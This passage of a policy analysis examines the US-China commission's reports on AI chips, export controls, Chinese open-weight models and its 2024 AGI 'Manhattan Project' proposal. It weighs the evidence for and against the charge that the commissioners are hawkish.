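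The timing does not show that *Two Loops* influenced the committees' inquiry either. They announced it on 29 April, 37 days after the paper came out, but their announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), gave other reasons: the growing use of Chinese models and the unauthorised copying of American models' abilities. Think tanks were reaching similar views. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that America's frontier-model strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress.

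The committees and Luong disagree about why Chinese models improved. Luong mostly credits shared models, inventive engineering and state support. The committees concluded that much of the apparent progress came from distilling American models. According to the federal advisory, six leading Chinese developers had done this on an industrial scale. Both explanations can be partly right, but if distillation matters as much as the committees believe, the digital loop depends on access to closed American models as well as chips.

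None of the committees' five main findings concerns data from Chinese factories, so their report provides evidence for the digital loop but not the physical one. It also contains some evidence against the idea that dependence is hard to escape. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

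The proposed remedies differ as well. Luong suggests work on technical standards, better measurement of how people use AI, and possibly a federal programme to speed its adoption in manufacturing. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees made 12 recommendations. These include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for tracing where models come from, and bans on using Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The bans would reduce American dependence on Chinese models, but would not stop Chinese manufacturers from using the same models to collect data.

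## Chips, the AGI proposal and the charge of hawkishness

Both of Luong's loops start from a base model, and training a good one still takes advanced chips. The Commission covers chips mainly in its annual reports. In the 2024 report, the commissioners also proposed a national programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which led critics to accuse them of helping to start an arms race.

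### China's position from chipmaking to models

Chapter 8 of the 2026 annual report, "Silicon to Sovereignty", is subtitled "from Wafer to Weights" and follows AI through those stages. The commissioners found that China was behind in most of the hardware. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that they judged China to be behind in chipmaking tools, the most advanced manufacturing, and memory, which has to supply data fast enough to keep a processor busy. They also ranked China's finished processors, including Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan chips, below the best from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

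Software is another obstacle. Many developers write their code for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips, so a laboratory that switches to Huawei may have to rewrite some of its code as well as buy new machines.

China is much stronger in the models themselves. Radio Free Asia reported that the commissioners worried more about Americans using Chinese open-weight models than about how strong the models were. They thought this use could create data and cybersecurity risks.

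The commissioners called the gap in computing power "substantial" and attributed it largely to US export controls. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimated its size in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026. They projected the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to all computing power available to Chinese firms under two policies. If Washington enforced its controls strictly, the ratio would double from 6 to 12 in 2027. If it let Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies, the ratio would peak at 7 in 2027 and fall to between 3 and 5 by 2030.

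The difference between the two projections supports the commissioners' view that controls matter, but China's own chip production also matters a great deal. Even with strict enforcement, Goujon and Reynolds's figure for 2030 ranges from 5 to 17 times, depending on how quickly Chinese factories expand.

The controls were also far from complete in 2026. The United States approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a House committee cited in CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Some of the approved buyers were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips in China in the third quarter, before it stopped shipping them. A Reuters review found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects that used Nvidia's restricted chips. The gap persisted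 despite all this, so it is probably due partly to China's manufacturing problems as well as to the rules on chip sales.

Press coverage focused on the finding that China's military is seeking Nvidia's best chips for AI weapons, command systems and logistics. This is good evidence that Chinese substitutes are inferior, since an army would normally prefer a domestic supplier, but it doesn't show how many Nvidia chips the military has obtained.

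A year earlier, in the 2025 annual report, USCC commissioners had emphasised the limits of the controls. They wrote that Chinese companies had made "notable progress" in AI and chips despite American and allied restrictions, and that chip bans had become leverage in trade talks. The two reports are compatible, because China can improve and still be behind. Together, though, they leave little room for evidence against the policy, because Chinese progress is taken as a reason to enforce the controls better and a Chinese lag as proof that they work.

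### Chip recommendations and government action

In 2025 the commissioners described enforcing export controls as a global problem that required close work with allies. Their 2026 chip recommendation is more specific. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the controls, so that anyone exporting advanced AI chips to China had to certify that the sale would not use up capacity the United States needed. According to Radio Free Asia, the certificate would cover three things:

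- advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut the best chips
- high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need
- advanced packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into one unit

In practice, this condition on sales could work much like a ban. If memory or packaging were scarce, an exporter could not honestly sign, and sales would stop until supply improved.

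Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia chips could often rent them abroad, and the commissioners reported that Chinese firms had done so in places such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against this practice, which was the government's largest move on chips that autumn. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day after the commission's annual report came out.

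Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Suppliers also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

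The 2026 report cannot have caused this rule, because the bureau announced it on 15 November, three days before the report's release. Officials had been working on the rule for some time, and Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had described a draft that the administration might share with industry as soon as September.

The Commission could still have had some influence through its earlier work or in private, since Kuiken talks informally with the under secretary of commerce. But BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so the under secretary, the Commission's best-documented contact, was not in charge of it.

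Goujon and Reynolds instead link the timing to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Megaspeed was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly pressed for action against the company for months. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations to its Entity List.

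Many members of Congress were also concerned about rented chips. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar said that China had been exploiting such gaps for years. The public record shows that the Commission and the government held similar views on this rule, but not that the Commission influenced it.

Others appear to have proposed measures for the annual defence bill before the commission did. Congress has passed this bill every year for more than half a century, so legislators often attach unrelated measures to it. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes a move in July to add three export control measures aimed at China. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services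 Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. The commissioners published their 2026 recommendations a month later.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the defence package. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the plan needed and that leaders expected to release the package within days. As of 5 December the package was not yet law.

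The most important of the three is the AI Overwatch Act, championed by the Republican senator Jim Banks. It would stop American companies from selling chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell series to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the US government allows into China case by case. The commissioners' certificate would have no such performance threshold or fixed period. Banks and the commissioners both want fewer advanced chips to reach China, but the bill doesn't look like an attempt to carry out the 2026 recommendation.

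Many people helped develop the broader strategy of using chips to slow Chinese AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces much of the Biden administration's thinking to a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two research organisations, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Because so many people argued for similar policies, a shared position is very weak evidence that the Commission persuaded anyone.

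### The 2024 proposal for an AGI programme

The first recommendation in the November 2024 annual report was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. The American Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and added that these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched an average professional at every kind of mental work might meet the first standard but would fail the second, so Congress could not have told from this definition when the programme had succeeded.

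On the day the report was released, the journalist Garrison Lovely published a critique in Obsolete, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. It mainly disputed commissioner Jacob Helberg's statement to Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. The commissioners had shown that China wanted to lead the world in AI, but that could mean better factories, profitable software companies or more capable weapons, none of which requires a plan to build AGI.

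Lovely also looked at a 2017 Chinese government plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Lovely considered this a normal target for industrial growth. The argument is only moderately strong, because the plan came out years before large language models made AGI a commercial goal, and a government could pursue AGI without putting it in a market forecast. Still, the burden of proof was on the commissioners, who were asking for a national programme.

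Some of Lovely's other objections are about technical competence. The report refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls the company OpenAI "a closed model". These mistakes suggest that too few AI specialists checked the text, though they are little evidence of China's intentions.

The writer Gwern relayed an account from Steve Hsu, whom Gwern described as a long-time China hawk. Hsu had met investors, officials and researchers in China and found no interest in an AI arms race. The people he met expected China to catch up within a few years of any American breakthrough and then make the products more cheaply. These were one visitor's impressions, but they carry more weight because he had long emphasized the strength of Chinese technology.

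Gwern also asked what the United States would do after winning. A lead of a year or two would frighten other countries into starting their own programmes, and the American government would have to attack those programmes, bargain with their owners or wait for them to catch up. The recommendation covers racing to AGI and acquiring it, but not what should happen afterwards.

Kuiken and Schriver defended the proposal in a 2025 interview with Axios. Kuiken, who had proposed it to the other commissioners, said that everyone in the field seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to get there first. The government would use contracts with AI companies, as it had with industry for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. The commissioners had left the details to the executive branch.

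Kuiken replied that the United States should not wait for evidence. He said China might turn out to be further ahead than expected at any time, and that the country should not rely on its intelligence agencies for a warning. Schriver was more worried about complacency than about a lack of regulation.

Their argument became more persuasive when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with its models. DeepSeek's success showed that a Chinese company could build strong models, but it did not show that Beijing had a national AGI project. A country that waits for certainty about a rival may find out too late, but that reasoning would justify a crash programme against any capable rival in any important technology, whatever the rival was doing.

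When asked about people losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but preferred that the American government have the technology rather than the Chinese government. Having the technology only helps if whoever builds it can control it, which is what the question was about.

Later evidence has been mixed for both sides. By 2026 Chinese models lagged American ones by months, a much smaller gap than Hsu's contacts seem to have had in mind. But Brookings found that Chinese developers were competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of Beijing's priorities. Luong's account of cheap open models and factory data also describes a country trying to spread AI through its economy. This evidence doesn't rule out a Chinese AGI programme, but Helberg's confident statement looks no better supported than it was in 2024.

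The idea found some support. *Why Washington Fixates on AI*, a Foreign Policy newsletter, reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, had called for a similar effort, though comparisons with the Manhattan Project are so common that she may not have taken hers from the Commission. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that also compared it with the Manhattan Project. However, the mission's purpose is to apply AI to scientific research using government data and computers, rather than to race for AGI.

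### The case for and against the charge

The AGI proposal is the critics' best example, because the commissioners asked for something drastic on very little evidence. Lovely compared it to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviets in fact had four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens. Lovely worried that a frightening claim from an official body spreads faster than its correction. Reuters had printed Helberg's statement unchallenged in a story of about 300 words, which far more people would read than the report.

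The commissioners visited China in July 2026 but failed to get many of the meetings they wanted. The visit can support either side of the argument over hawkishness. Beijing may regard the Commission as hostile, or Chinese companies may have seen little to gain from meeting an American body that studies security threats. In either case, the commissioners heard less from the people they write about, which makes one-sided work more likely. But a group interested only in confirming its views would have had little reason to make the trip.

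The Commission's defenders can point out that its mandate is to look for risks to national security, which explains its choice of subjects and why it reports little good news about trade. But the mandate doesn't justify relying on weak evidence, and it left the commissioners free to write that they did not know whether China was racing for AGI.

The other defence is that both parties choose the commissioners, so the Commission does not speak only for one party's hardliners. But Axios described a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China, and commissioners who share that goal have little reason to question it. The unanimous votes show that the Commission is close to the centre of opinion in Washington, which may itself be hawkish.

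The wording of the publications is a more direct test of the charge of hawkishness. Chapter titles in the annual report are often accusations. The 2026 report has a chapter called "China's Predatory Diplomacy in Latin America" and another on how China "Is Turning Data into Assets and Ammunition". The staff's own study of Chinese data policy has a much milder title, *The People's Republic of Data*, and much of it is about accounting rules and disappointing data exchanges. The difference in tone is partly justified, because the data chapter also covers stolen data and the staff paper does not.

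The introduction to the 2025 report has the same harsh tone as the chapter titles. The commissioners called Russia and Iran "malign actors" and wrote that China ultimately wanted to replace America as the leading power, first in the Indo-Pacific and later worldwide. But they also wrote that there was "no indication that China is planning an imminent invasion" of Taiwan and described serious weaknesses in the Chinese economy.

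Staff papers have this problem too. Luong writes in the first key finding of *Two Loops* that China "has opted to go all in" on open-source AI, but the body leaves open whether Chinese laboratories chose this approach or had to adopt it. A congressional aide who read only the key findings would see only the stronger claim.

The commissioners' recommendations have also made stronger claims than the staff's work. In 2024, the staff wrote cautiously about humanoid robots and proposed no import ban, but 40 days later the commissioners asked Congress to consider one. On AGI, Helberg's statement to the press went further than anything in the report.

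The 2026 recommendations fit this pattern less well, because on both chips and Chinese open-weight models the commissioners asked for weaker restrictions than some of the legislators they advise. On chips, they proposed a certificate while senators were preparing a ban. On Chinese open-weight models, they asked for clearer disclosure of where a model comes from, and for independent security assessments and time-limited authorisation for designated uses, such as critical infrastructure and sensitive personal data. Two days later, the House committees that had investigated Chinese models recommended banning some uses.
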